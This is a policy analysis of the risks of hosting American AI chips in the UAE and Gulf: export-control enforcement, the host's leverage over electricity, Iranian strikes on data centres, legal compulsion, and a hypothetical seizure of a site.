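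The Remote Access Security Act would address chip rental by giving BIS clear legal authority over the use of controlled chips through a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. BIS's November rule already covers some of this use, but only indirectly, through controls on the hardware. A statute would be harder for an operator to challenge in court and for a later administration to abandon. It could also cover chips that are already abroad and never move again.

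A third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block certain chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The bill would do little about a customer in Abu Dhabi that hides its identity.

The Megaspeed affair has given the chip bills more momentum. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported in mid-November that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had urged Congress to pass several bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Supporters wanted to attach them to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. But the executive branch would still issue licences and investigate violations, so new laws would not by themselves have made Commerce act sooner against Megaspeed.

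### Penalties and the will to use them

Washington's options depend heavily on whom it wants to punish.

| Target | Main sanctions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An American operator | Criminal charges, fines, loss of export privileges | Evidence may be in the host country |
| A local operator | Entity List, refusal of licences, charges against people or assets within reach | Chips already delivered keep working |
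| A host state | New licence requirements, a lower country group, import restrictions | Damage to an alliance and to American companies at the site |

American operators have the most to lose. Individuals who wilfully violate export law can face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil fines of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The US government does sometimes punish large American companies for violations involving their foreign branches. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by way of South Korea.

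How well such fines deter violations depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an illegal deal is worth $100 million and earns the operator a profit of $30 million. A fine of twice the deal's value would be $200 million, so the operator would lose money on average if the chance of being fined were above 15%, since 15% of $200 million is $30 million. The chance could easily be lower than that if the customer is well hidden, though executives may fear prison more than the fine.

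A local operator with no American assets can ignore a fine, but being put on the Entity List would cut it off from new chips and from American spare parts and software. Listing would do much less to deter a front company set up for a single purchase, because its owners could register another one under a new name. This may be why BIS included six related companies when it listed Megaspeed.

Blacklisting G42 would do more damage than blacklisting a front company or an ordinary local operator. It would stop work on Stargate UAE and hurt G42's American partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, which would all have reasons to ask Washington for a quieter solution. In the closest precedent, a 2022 allegation about Huawei, Washington bargained with G42 and later approved chips for it. That outcome may have served American interests better than a blacklisting, but it also suggested to other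 companies that a serious allegation could end in a deal.

The Megaspeed case also gives reason to doubt that violations would be punished. According to Inquisitr, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted limits on Chinese renting of AI chips because he feared more trade tension with China, and that his department delayed acting even though Trump had approved action three times. If trade concerns could delay a rule the president had approved, they could also keep a military partner that invests heavily in American companies from being punished.

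Washington has, however, shown some willingness to burden a friendly host because of the risk of diversion. Its November rule imposed licence requirements on five countries, including Singapore, a close security partner, although it left the UAE's July exemptions in place.

Congress may also make violations harder to overlook. Mollman (2026) reports in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at the Commerce Department. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December 2026, and Democrats will take control of both chambers a few weeks later. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick.

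If G42 broke the rules, the easiest sanction would probably be to let its approval expire on 6 April 2027. BIS could do this without accusing anyone, and could restore the approval after private negotiations. If BIS renews the approval without another deadline, punishing G42 after that date will again require an open decision to act against a partner.

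## Dependence on the host's electricity

If the United States punishes a host state by withholding new chips, the host can respond by cutting off electricity to the chips it already has. Electricity is also the usual reason given for building in the Gulf, so chip owners are drawn there by a resource that the host can cut off.

### How much cheap power saves

The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) describes the region's abundant energy as a structural advantage over countries that are short of it. Amin Nasser, chief executive of the Saudi oil company Aramco, has promised AI companies the world's cheapest energy for data centres, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch?*. An American energy analyst told the same outlet that cheap electricity was Saudi Arabia's "one real comparative advantage" in AI, and that by almost every other measure it would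 be better to build elsewhere.

Estimates of electricity prices in the Gulf and the United States vary. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* gives 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial users in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, roughly half the American rate. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* gives 5 to 7 cents for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025) uses 7.7 cents for the UAE and 10.9 for Texas. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates 8.34 cents for the United States by giving more weight to states with more data centre projects.

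Even the lowest Gulf electricity price saves a chip owner little, because chips cost far more than electricity. In Epoch AI's model, a 1-gigawatt American site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. It uses about 7,100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, which costs $590 million, or 7% of the total. Paying 5 or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.34 would reduce the total by 2% to 3%.

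KAPSARC, a Saudi research centre, made a much larger estimate. Marks reports in *The Landlord Question* that it calculated the kingdom's electricity tariffs reduce the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%. By Epoch AI's figures, even free electricity would save only 7%, so KAPSARC may have left out the cost of the chips.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that water constraints also raise construction costs by up to $1.50 per watt in dry regions such as West Asia, or up to $150 million for a 100-megawatt site. Energy constraints add a similar amount in Europe and North America, $1.06 to $1.38 per watt.

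### The value of starting early

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what drives the choice of location. They compared the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the UAE, India, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Finland, France and Germany. In the model, a large cloud company builds on an empty site, pays with its own cash, and installs Nvidia GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years.

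The model assumes that each chip initially earns $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, and that revenue is the same in every country. It counts 12 years of cash flow plus a final value of eight times average annual earnings, all discounted at about 6% a year. The results are averages of two cases. In one, the company waits for a grid connection. In the other, it starts earlier with its own gas turbines and connects to the grid later.

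The American site has a lifetime value of about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

| Change at the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Gas turbine prices double | $168 million |
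| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A company should therefore prefer paying double for electricity to waiting another year. This makes time to power, the time from a project's approval to running chips, the most important difference between countries. The estimated time is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

The UAE site's lead over the American site is only 3.5% of lifetime value. The paper estimates that a three-month delay costs $178 million, so the two-month difference in timing should be worth about $120 million, or a third of the lead. The rest presumably comes from taxes and other costs. About 2% more revenue at the American site would close the lead, as would a war that delayed Emirati construction by six months and raised costs.

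The 22-month estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on forecasts for Stargate UAE. It implies that chips would be running there by about March 2027, 22 months after the campus was announced in May 2025. Khazna finished the first buildings in December 2026, so the project could still meet that date even though it missed its own target.

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compares only the United States and the UAE. It estimates that building and running a 100-megawatt site costs about the same in both. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that their study and GovAI's both found no large cost advantage for the UAE.

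The two analyses differ mainly in what they include. GovAI compares costs but leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, partly because data were scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also include revenue, which lets them estimate the cost of waiting.

GovAI also concludes that energy is cheaper in the United States than in the UAE, contrary to the usual claim. Some published prices make this plausible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 7.5 cents for American power, slightly less than the 7.7 cents that *Datacenters in the Desert* gives for the UAE. At a Gulf price of 5 or 6 cents, power would be cheaper in the UAE. GovAI made its estimates before the UAE had any site of 100 megawatts or more, so Khazna's new buildings should soon provide better evidence.

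GovAI suggests explanations other than cheap power for the interest in the UAE: subsidies, expectations of lower costs later, business opportunities that come with the investment, or a hedge against American delays. The hedge matters most for control, because a company that went to Abu Dhabi because it could not get power elsewhere will find it much harder to leave than one that went to save on electricity and could move to another cheap location.

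### Raising the price or cutting the power

A 100-megawatt load running all year uses 876 GWh of electricity (100 MW × 8,760 hours). At 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $44 million to $53 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The table compares how much money the owner could lose if the host raised the price of electricity or cut the power.

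| What the host does | Approximate cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Doubles the price for a year | $44–53 million |
| Cuts the power for a day | $7 million |
| Cuts the power for a week | $46 million |
| Cuts the power for a month | $200 million |

A week without power thus costs the owner about as much as a year's electricity. Doubling the electricity price would take only about 2% of the site's early revenue. Even at ten times the price, electricity would take about a fifth of that revenue, and the owner would probably keep the site running. A higher price would bring the host money, but is unlikely to make an American operator admit a barred customer or hand over administrator rights. It would take a larger share of revenue later, since the chips earn less as they age. If revenue fell to $40 million a month, doubling the price would take about 10% of it.

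Electricity prices may rise even without a dispute. A researcher at Imperial College London told Middle East Eye that the price of electricity in Saudi Arabia is "whatever the government wants it to be". Abu Dhabi's energy department is preparing a special tariff that would charge data centres what it costs to supply them, to avoid passing that cost on to households and small businesses, according to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*.

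At full scale, the 5-gigawatt campus would use almost 44,000 GWh a year, so every cent of subsidy per kilowatt-hour would cost Abu Dhabi about $440 million a year. Marks sees a similar problem in Saudi Arabia, where AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030 if they grow quickly. The state can easily absorb the subsidy when data centres use 1% of the electricity, but at 11% it might have to charge some customers more.

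Cutting the power is a much stronger threat. A month without power at the 100-megawatt site would cost the utility about $4 million in lost sales and the chip owner about $200 million. The host could also limit supply without openly threatening anyone. In summer, for example, the utility might order the site to reduce its load by 20% and blame a shortage. If the order lasted a month, the owner would lose about $40 million and would struggle to prove that the shortage was an excuse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that real outages could also become more likely if the UAE's grid does not keep up with the country's rapid construction.

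A power cut directly threatens the site's operation, but it gives the host neither the chips' computing power nor readable model weights, because the decrypted copy in a chip's memory disappears and the owner may hold the keys abroad. An operator that fears losing $200 million a month may also become less willing to report a violation by a company close to the host government.

### Who controls the supply

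Nearly every part of Abu Dhabi's electricity supply is tied to the state. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), a state utility, plans and buys power and water and decides which plants run, according to Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE’s AI strategy and net zero goals*. TAQA, the Abu Dhabi National Energy Company, builds and owns power plants and sells their output to EWEC.

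The two companies announced a $9.8 billion programme for AI and clean energy in April 2025. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) lists 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels, 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, a 1-gigawatt gas plant and new grid equipment. The gas plant, Al Dhafra, should open in 2027 and has a 24-year contract with EWEC, according to MEES, an energy newsletter. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source who said the plant was meant to back up the solar project.

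Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026) reports that TAQA, EWEC and two foreign companies completed financing in November for a $2.1 billion gas-fired plant. Foreign investment in a power plant gives a chip owner little protection, because the utility still decides where the electricity goes.

According to Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, UAE rules prevent data centre operators from signing their own power purchase agreements, so a chip owner there cannot avoid the utility by buying directly from a power plant. Operators can only put solar panels on their roofs or buy renewable energy certificates, which supply no electricity. Dubai limits rooftop solar to about 2 megawatts per plot, or 2% of what a 100-megawatt site needs.

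This central control helps the UAE build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, whereas an American project must deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The same officials could direct the utilities to put a data centre last. Khazna presumably distributes the power and cooling inside the Abu Dhabi campus, so it might be possible to shut down an American company's halls while G42's kept running.

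A data centre also depends on its host for water. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that 1,024 AI chips in the UAE, cooled by evaporation, would use 34.3 million litres a year. With the same cooling, the roughly 50,000 GB300s in a 100-megawatt site would need about 1.7 billion litres a year. Much of the country's water comes from desalination plants, which also need energy. Closed cooling systems use far less water but more electricity, especially when it is 50°C outside.

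### Running without the grid

Many American developers generate power on site to avoid waiting for the grid. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee, for example, has used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project with on-site power can start operating in 18 months, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid. But on-site power costs more, large turbines can take two to three years to arrive, and supplying several gigawatts this way is difficult. Most operators therefore treat it as temporary.

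Stargate UAE may have its own turbines too. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity*, which relays information from SemiAnalysis, describes four gas turbines on the site. Together they could produce about 1.3 gigawatts in ideal conditions and 1 gigawatt in the desert heat. On-site turbines protect a data centre if the grid fails, but offer little protection against a government that controls their fuel. It is unclear who owns the turbines at Stargate UAE, but even if OpenAI does, the UAE could stop their gas at the pipeline.

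To withstand a deliberate power cut, the owner needs energy that is already inside the fence. The next table shows what this would take, assuming that a generator burns a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour and a road tanker carries 36,000 litres. The solar figures are scaled from the state's project, which should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock.

| | 100 megawatts | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
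| Electricity used in a day | 2.4 GWh | 120 GWh |
| Diesel for a day | 0.6 million litres, or 17 tankers | 30 million litres, or 830 tankers |
| How long 19 GWh of batteries would last | 190 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Solar panels for constant power | 520 megawatts | 26 gigawatts |
| Batteries to go with the panels | 1.9 GWh | 95 GWh |

The owner of a 100-megawatt site could store enough diesel to run it for a week, about 4.2 million litres, in a few large tanks. That would leave time to save a training run and move customers to other sites. A 5-gigawatt site would need 210 million litres for a week, and any new deliveries would use roads that the host controls.

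The 19 GWh of batteries in the table are part of the state's programme, so they could help during an accidental outage but not if the state decided to cut the power. Solar power needs no fuel deliveries, but supplying the whole campus would take five times as many panels as the state's project. The host would have to provide the land, and current rules would not let an operator contract for that power directly.

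### Hosts that have rationed power

Governments have restricted electricity for data centres before, usually by refusing new ones. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, largely because of their energy use. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* notes that Singapore's shortage of land and power pushed growth across the border into Johor, Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator turned away most new data centres around Dublin for several years. Existing sites kept running in both countries, so the restrictions limited companies' growth without disrupting their services.

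In January 2022, Kazakhstan cut off electricity to cryptocurrency miners during a winter power shortage. Many of them had arrived from China only months earlier, after China banned mining. Like AI companies, miners fill buildings with specialised chips that need a lot of electricity. The case shows that a government will disconnect such machines when power runs short. But Kazakhstan was not trying to force concessions from a foreign owner, and the miners' equipment was much easier to move than an AI cluster.

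Data centres in the United States can also have their electricity cut. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The owner of a data centre in Texas can challenge a wrongful disconnection in American courts, whereas the owner of one in Abu Dhabi would have to take its dispute to the host's authorities or rely on a contract or treaty.

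The UAE will be more tempted to ration power as the campus grows. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If a heatwave or a failed power plant caused a shortage, disconnecting data centres would be an obvious way to keep homes cool.

### Could the Gulf become an OPEC for computing?

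Phillips-Robins and colleagues' comparison to OPEC holds only if losing a single-digit share of the world's computing is enough to cause real harm. The oil shock of late 1973 is some evidence for this, since cuts by Arab producers removed about 7% of world output and prices roughly quadrupled.

The Gulf's data centre capacity would have to grow a lot to reach such a share. The UAE has 358 megawatts of data centres and should have about 950 by 2028, according to EnterpriseAM. McKinsey counts 83 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, so the UAE has about 0.4% of the total.

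Strategy&'s *The gigawatt bubble* forecasts 4 gigawatts or more of data-centre capacity in the Gulf in 2030, while SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 6 in the Middle East. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, at KAPSARC, project world capacity of 224 gigawatts, which would give the region about 2% to 3%. Its share of AI computing could be higher, because many data centres do other work. If AI sites use about 100 gigawatts in 2030, as Epoch AI expects, the 5-gigawatt campus alone would account for about 5% of that once complete.

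That might still cause less disruption than a similar cut in oil. If the world's AI chips were busy 70% of the time, as the Carnegie model assumes, and 5% of them went offline, the rest could do all the work by running 74% of the time. But the spare time may come at night or on a competitor's chips. The current chip shortage also suggests there is less slack than 70% average use would leave.

The loss would be very uneven, however. A power cut at the campus would hit OpenAI and the other tenants directly, while a company with no chips there might gain customers. The host could therefore have much more leverage over a few important American companies than over the world price of computing.

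Cutting off electricity would also cost the host more than withholding oil costs an oil producer, because oil left in the ground can be sold later, while a chip's idle hours can't be recovered. At the revenue rate in the Carnegie model, a 5-gigawatt campus would earn about $10 billion a month when its chips were new. If G42 owned a fifth of them, it would lose $2 billion for every month of a complete shutdown, on top of about $200 million in lost electricity sales. A selective cut would avoid most of G42's loss. But either kind of cut would deter future tenants, leave new power plants without their main customers, and put the next delivery of American chips at risk.

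OPEC's members also have to act together. Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for the same AI companies, so if the UAE cut off its tenants, Saudi Arabia would have a reason to welcome them. Marks describes Saudi ambitions for an OPEC-like role in computing. But a host with empty data centres has little leverage, and Marks doubts that there are enough Western customers to fill those the Gulf is planning.

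Whether the tenants could leave depends on how much computing they need to move. Running finished models is easier to move than training, but Marks argues that a tenant cannot change hosts as easily as an oil buyer changes suppliers, because its data, models and customer relationships are tied to the site. A company that kept copies of its models elsewhere could move a small service within hours if it had spare chips. To replace a full gigawatt, it would probably have to build a new site, which takes about two years even in the United States. Leaving would also be hard because of the same power shortage that led the company to the Gulf.

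For now, the leading American developers have limited exposure. According to Marks, they have secured most of their training capacity through 2027 under long-term agreements with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so they have little left to place in the Gulf.

Owners could also limit their exposure later by restricting how much of their computing they put in one country. Suppose a company's chips are busy 70% of the time on average, and it could run them at 90% in an emergency. It could then lose up to 22% of them and still do all its work, because the remaining 78% running at 90% would do about as much as all of them at 70%. Such a company could refuse the host's demands and absorb the loss if it had a tenth of its computing in Abu Dhabi, but it would probably have to negotiate if it had half there.

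## War, seizure and legal compulsion

A company that keeps copies of its work in several countries can survive the loss of one site. Many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf needed such copies in 2026, after Iran attacked the data centres that ran their systems.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that putting out fires had caused water damage in some cases (Fortune, 2026).

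At one of the Emirati sites, the fire department shut off the building's power and generators while it fought the fire, according to Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026). Any operator would accept that, but it meant local officials decided when the machines stopped. A damaged building full of firefighters and repair crews is also much harder to guard.

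AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power and networks, so that a customer with copies in two zones can survive the failure of either. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware. Spreading copies across zones works best when failures are unrelated. If each of two zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, independent failures would hit both in only one month in 10,000, but that estimate doesn't apply when an attacker targets both.

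According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Having an American operator may reassure the US government, but in Bahrain it also gave Iran a reason to attack.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map marking its supposed location. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

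In June, the United States and Iran reached a deal to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July and missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran claimed it had destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the two damaged UAE zones. It was still working on the other UAE zone. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

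AWS said in a statement that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company promised to replace the equipment and give an update "in the coming months". It had apparently not announced a reopening date by early December, nine months after the first strikes.

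On 5 December, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described the war between the United States and Iran as having no end in sight. President Trump had ruled out further agreements with Iran a few days earlier, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

### What the war adds to the cost

Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, so owners need separate war cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of such cover in the Gulf rose from about $260,000 to $5 million for every $100 million insured after the fighting began. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover.

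The same paper estimates how two versions of the war would affect a 100-megawatt site in the UAE.

| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | Six months | One year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

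The American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, so the UAE site would be worth roughly $170 million less in a short war and $780 million less in a prolonged one. The prolonged war would move the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model.

The evidence so far is mixed on which version is closer. The war has lasted much of the year, but Khazna finished the first Stargate buildings only a few months late. The insurance assumptions look optimistic. If the quoted price is a yearly rate, fully insuring a site would cost 5% of its value a year, five times the rate assumed for the prolonged war. For a $10 billion site, that is $500 million a year instead of $100 million. Prices may have fallen since the first weeks of fighting, but an owner that cannot buy enough cover has to bear part of the risk itself.

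The UAE is trying to reduce that risk. Besides spreading the campus over several locations, officials are considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, mountain sites. Reuters' sources also described blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Brookings doubts that such measures can reliably stop long attacks by cheap drones, which can also target the power supply outside the walls.

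Air defence also increases the operator's dependence on the host. An American company can hire its own guards, but the Emirati armed forces would presumably control the interceptors and jammers around the company's buildings.

Some tenants may be waiting to see how the war develops. As of September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

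### What a host can order by law

A host government can often get what it wants from a data centre without force, by ordering the operator to disclose data, open the building, change a service or keep it running.

The UAE's criminal procedure law, Federal Decree-Law No. 38 of 2022, lets prosecutors search premises and seize items connected with a suspected crime. The country's data protection law, No. 45 of 2021, gives little protection against the state because it does not cover government data or personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Saudi Arabia's data protection law allows a company to disclose personal data when a public body requests it for security purposes.

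Emirati law can also affect how a service runs. Under the cybercrime law, No. 34 of 2021, a company that ignores an order to remove or block illegal online content faces a fine of up to 10 million dirhams, about $2.7 million. Prosecutors might apply this to a chatbot's answers. The same law punishes anyone who deliberately damages or stops an information system. An American company that shut down its own machines would have a defence, but its local staff might have to argue it in an Emirati court.

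The UAE constitution protects private property and allows the state to take it only for the public benefit, according to law and with just compensation. Martial law can suspend these protections. As of 2025, American investors also lacked the protection of a bilateral investment treaty between the United States and the UAE.

Friendly democracies have similar powers. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give a minister the power to block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Production continued, but China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. A supplier's retaliation can therefore work quickly when the host depends on a steady flow of parts, but a data centre full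 of new chips does not depend on one.

### When American law requires the opposite

An operator has a harder problem when obeying the host country would break the law at home, as Microsoft found in Brazil. Brazilian authorities ordered the company to hand over users' communications that it stored in the United States, but American law prohibited it from giving them directly to a foreign government. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in February 2016 that Brazil had fined the company's local subsidiary and criminally charged one of its executives there.

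The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets providers answer certain requests from a foreign government directly if that government has signed an agreement with Washington that includes safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. By 2025 only Britain and Australia had such agreements in force. If an Emirati prosecutor demanded a dissident's conversations with an American AI system, the provider could still face the choice that Microsoft faced in Brazil.

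The operator's position would be weaker in Abu Dhabi, however, because the data would be on site. Brazil could only punish Microsoft for refusing, whereas Emirati police could seize the servers. Encryption would help if the keys were kept elsewhere, but a court could order local staff to make the system record future conversations before encrypting them.

Orders to keep a service running create a similar conflict. The US government might tell an American operator to stop serving the UAE, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, while an Emirati court orders the operator to continue. Executives in California would probably obey the US government, because American courts can imprison them and fine the parent company. Employees in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to obey the Emirati court. The company might then cut off the service from abroad while its local staff tried to restore it.

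### A seizure, hour by hour

Suppose relations break down completely and the UAE government takes over an American-run site with 50,000 GB300 chips. The site holds a developer's best model, but the encryption keys are on a server in the United States. The machines need fresh permission from that server every six hours. Without it, they erase their working keys and stop. The timeline is hypothetical and assumes a well-prepared host.

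| Time | The host | The owner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Police remove the staff from their consoles and cut the outside network links, but leave the power on | Staff abroad lose contact with the site |
| 15 minutes | Local engineers look for administrator accounts that are still open | Staff try backup links and telephone the site, unsure whether this is a raid or a broken cable |
| 1 hour | Specialists try to read the model from the memory of running machines | Managers assume a raid, block the site's accounts on the company's other systems and refuse to renew permission |
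| 6 hours | The specialists lose access to any machine they have not yet broken into | The American model has stopped; customers move to other sites |
| 1 day | Engineers begin to wipe the servers and install new software | Washington halts chip deliveries, and suppliers end support |
| 1 to 2 weeks | The first racks run a model with published weights | The owner still cannot recover the chips |

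The owner's best chance to act is before the host cuts the network. Overwriting 2 terabytes of weights on a drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second would take almost seven minutes. Deleting the encryption key takes a fraction of a second and leaves the stored files unreadable. But someone has to be able to give that order at any hour, without waiting for lawyers and executives to agree.

Once the links are down, the owner cannot send remote commands and has to rely on whatever it built into the machines beforehand. A satellite connection might provide a second route, though equipment meant to jam drones might block that too.

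With the six-hour timer, the host has a working copy of the model for six hours at most. A one-hour timer would be safer against theft but would stop the site whenever it lost contact for more than an hour. In September 2025, for example, several undersea cables in the Red Sea failed and slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East, although the company could reroute it. At the revenue rate in the Carnegie model, a false alarm that stopped a 100-megawatt site for a day would cost about $7 million. That may be worth paying to protect a developer's best model, but not to protect an old one that anyone can download.

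The timer would also have no effect on a copy an insider made before the raid. At a site run by G42, the government might not need a raid, since local staff would already have administrator access and the company's chairman is the national security adviser.

### What the host could still run

After the American model stops running, the host still has the chips. The owner can delete its software, cancel accounts and withdraw technical help, but it has no reliable way to disable a chip permanently from abroad. Nvidia has opposed building in a switch that would do this. The owner might try to damage the firmware, the basic software inside the machines, but engineers with the hardware could probably reinstall much of it.

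The host's engineers would need drivers, networking software and a model. Many of the tools are free to download, and the host could save copies in advance. The engineers could run a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 for ministries, the army or paying customers. Abu Dhabi has people with relevant experience at Core42 and Khazna, but keeping thousands of liquid-cooled chips working together without the manufacturer's help would be difficult.

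They could also train new models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. A GB300 can do about 2.5 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as an H800, so 50,000 of them could in theory repeat that run in 22 hours. Inexperienced engineers would take longer, but even at a tenth of that efficiency they would finish in nine or ten days.

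Cutting off spare parts to a seized site would take effect slowly. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about half of them from faults in the chips or their memory. Even if every such fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. A host could also repair some machines with parts from broken ones. GB300 racks are more complicated and may fail more often, but the site would probably remain useful for years.

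### Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal

Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal is a useful test of whether a host country can run infrastructure it has seized. A Paris-based company, 44% owned by the British government, operated the canal under a concession due to expire in 1968. On 26 July 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced in a speech that Egypt was nationalising the company. The name of the canal's builder, de Lesseps, was the signal for Egyptian teams to take over the company's offices, which they did while Nasser was still speaking.

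The company's strongest remaining leverage was its staff. Ships needed pilots to get through the canal, and only about a fifth of the roughly 200 pilots were Egyptian. Most of the foreign pilots walked out in mid-September, and many in London and Paris expected traffic to collapse. Egypt kept the ships moving by having its own pilots work longer hours and by recruiting others from countries such as Greece, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

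The canal closed only after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn. Egypt sank ships to block it, and it did not fully reopen until April 1957. The foreign owners never regained control, although Egypt agreed in 1958 to compensate them.

This supports the prediction that local engineers could replace foreign operators sooner than the owner expects. It also suggests that a military attempt to recover a site could destroy it. The United States could probably bomb a captured data centre, which would keep the chips from a hostile government but not return them to the owner.

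The comparison is less useful over several years, because a canal does not become obsolete as chips do. A chip owner could also make model weights unreadable from abroad, while the canal's owner in Paris had no equivalent option.

### Does the alliance make seizure unlikely?

Supporters of hosting can reply that the UAE has strong reasons not to do any of this. It depends on American weapons as well as chips, and American troops are stationed close to the campus. In March 2025 it also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Washington could freeze those investments in response, as President Carter froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets in November 1979, ten days after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran.

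The war has strengthened the relationship in some ways. Just Security suggests that the July 2026 export exemption was partly a reward for the UAE's support against Iran.

The Gulf's alliance with the United States did not stop Iran from attacking. Before the war, some observers thought the Gulf's AI deals would help secure American protection. Nakhoul (2026) reported in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* that by June the war had left Gulf confidence in that protection "deeply shaken".

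Iran's attacks are only indirect evidence about whether the UAE would seize an American site, because Washington has much more influence over a partner than over an enemy it is already bombing. The UAE would lose chips, weapons and investments by doing so, whereas Iran had none of these to lose. A hostile seizure by the present Emirati government therefore seems unlikely.

However, an alliance can end before a data centre wears out. Iran was a close American partner until its 1979 revolution. The new government inherited 79 American F-14 fighters and kept some flying for decades despite an embargo on spare parts.

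A wartime request from a friendly government is more likely than a raid. If Emirati commanders needed more computing for air defence, they could ask an American operator to set aside part of its site, and the US government might well approve. The operator would then have to move customers elsewhere, and the site would become a more obvious military target.

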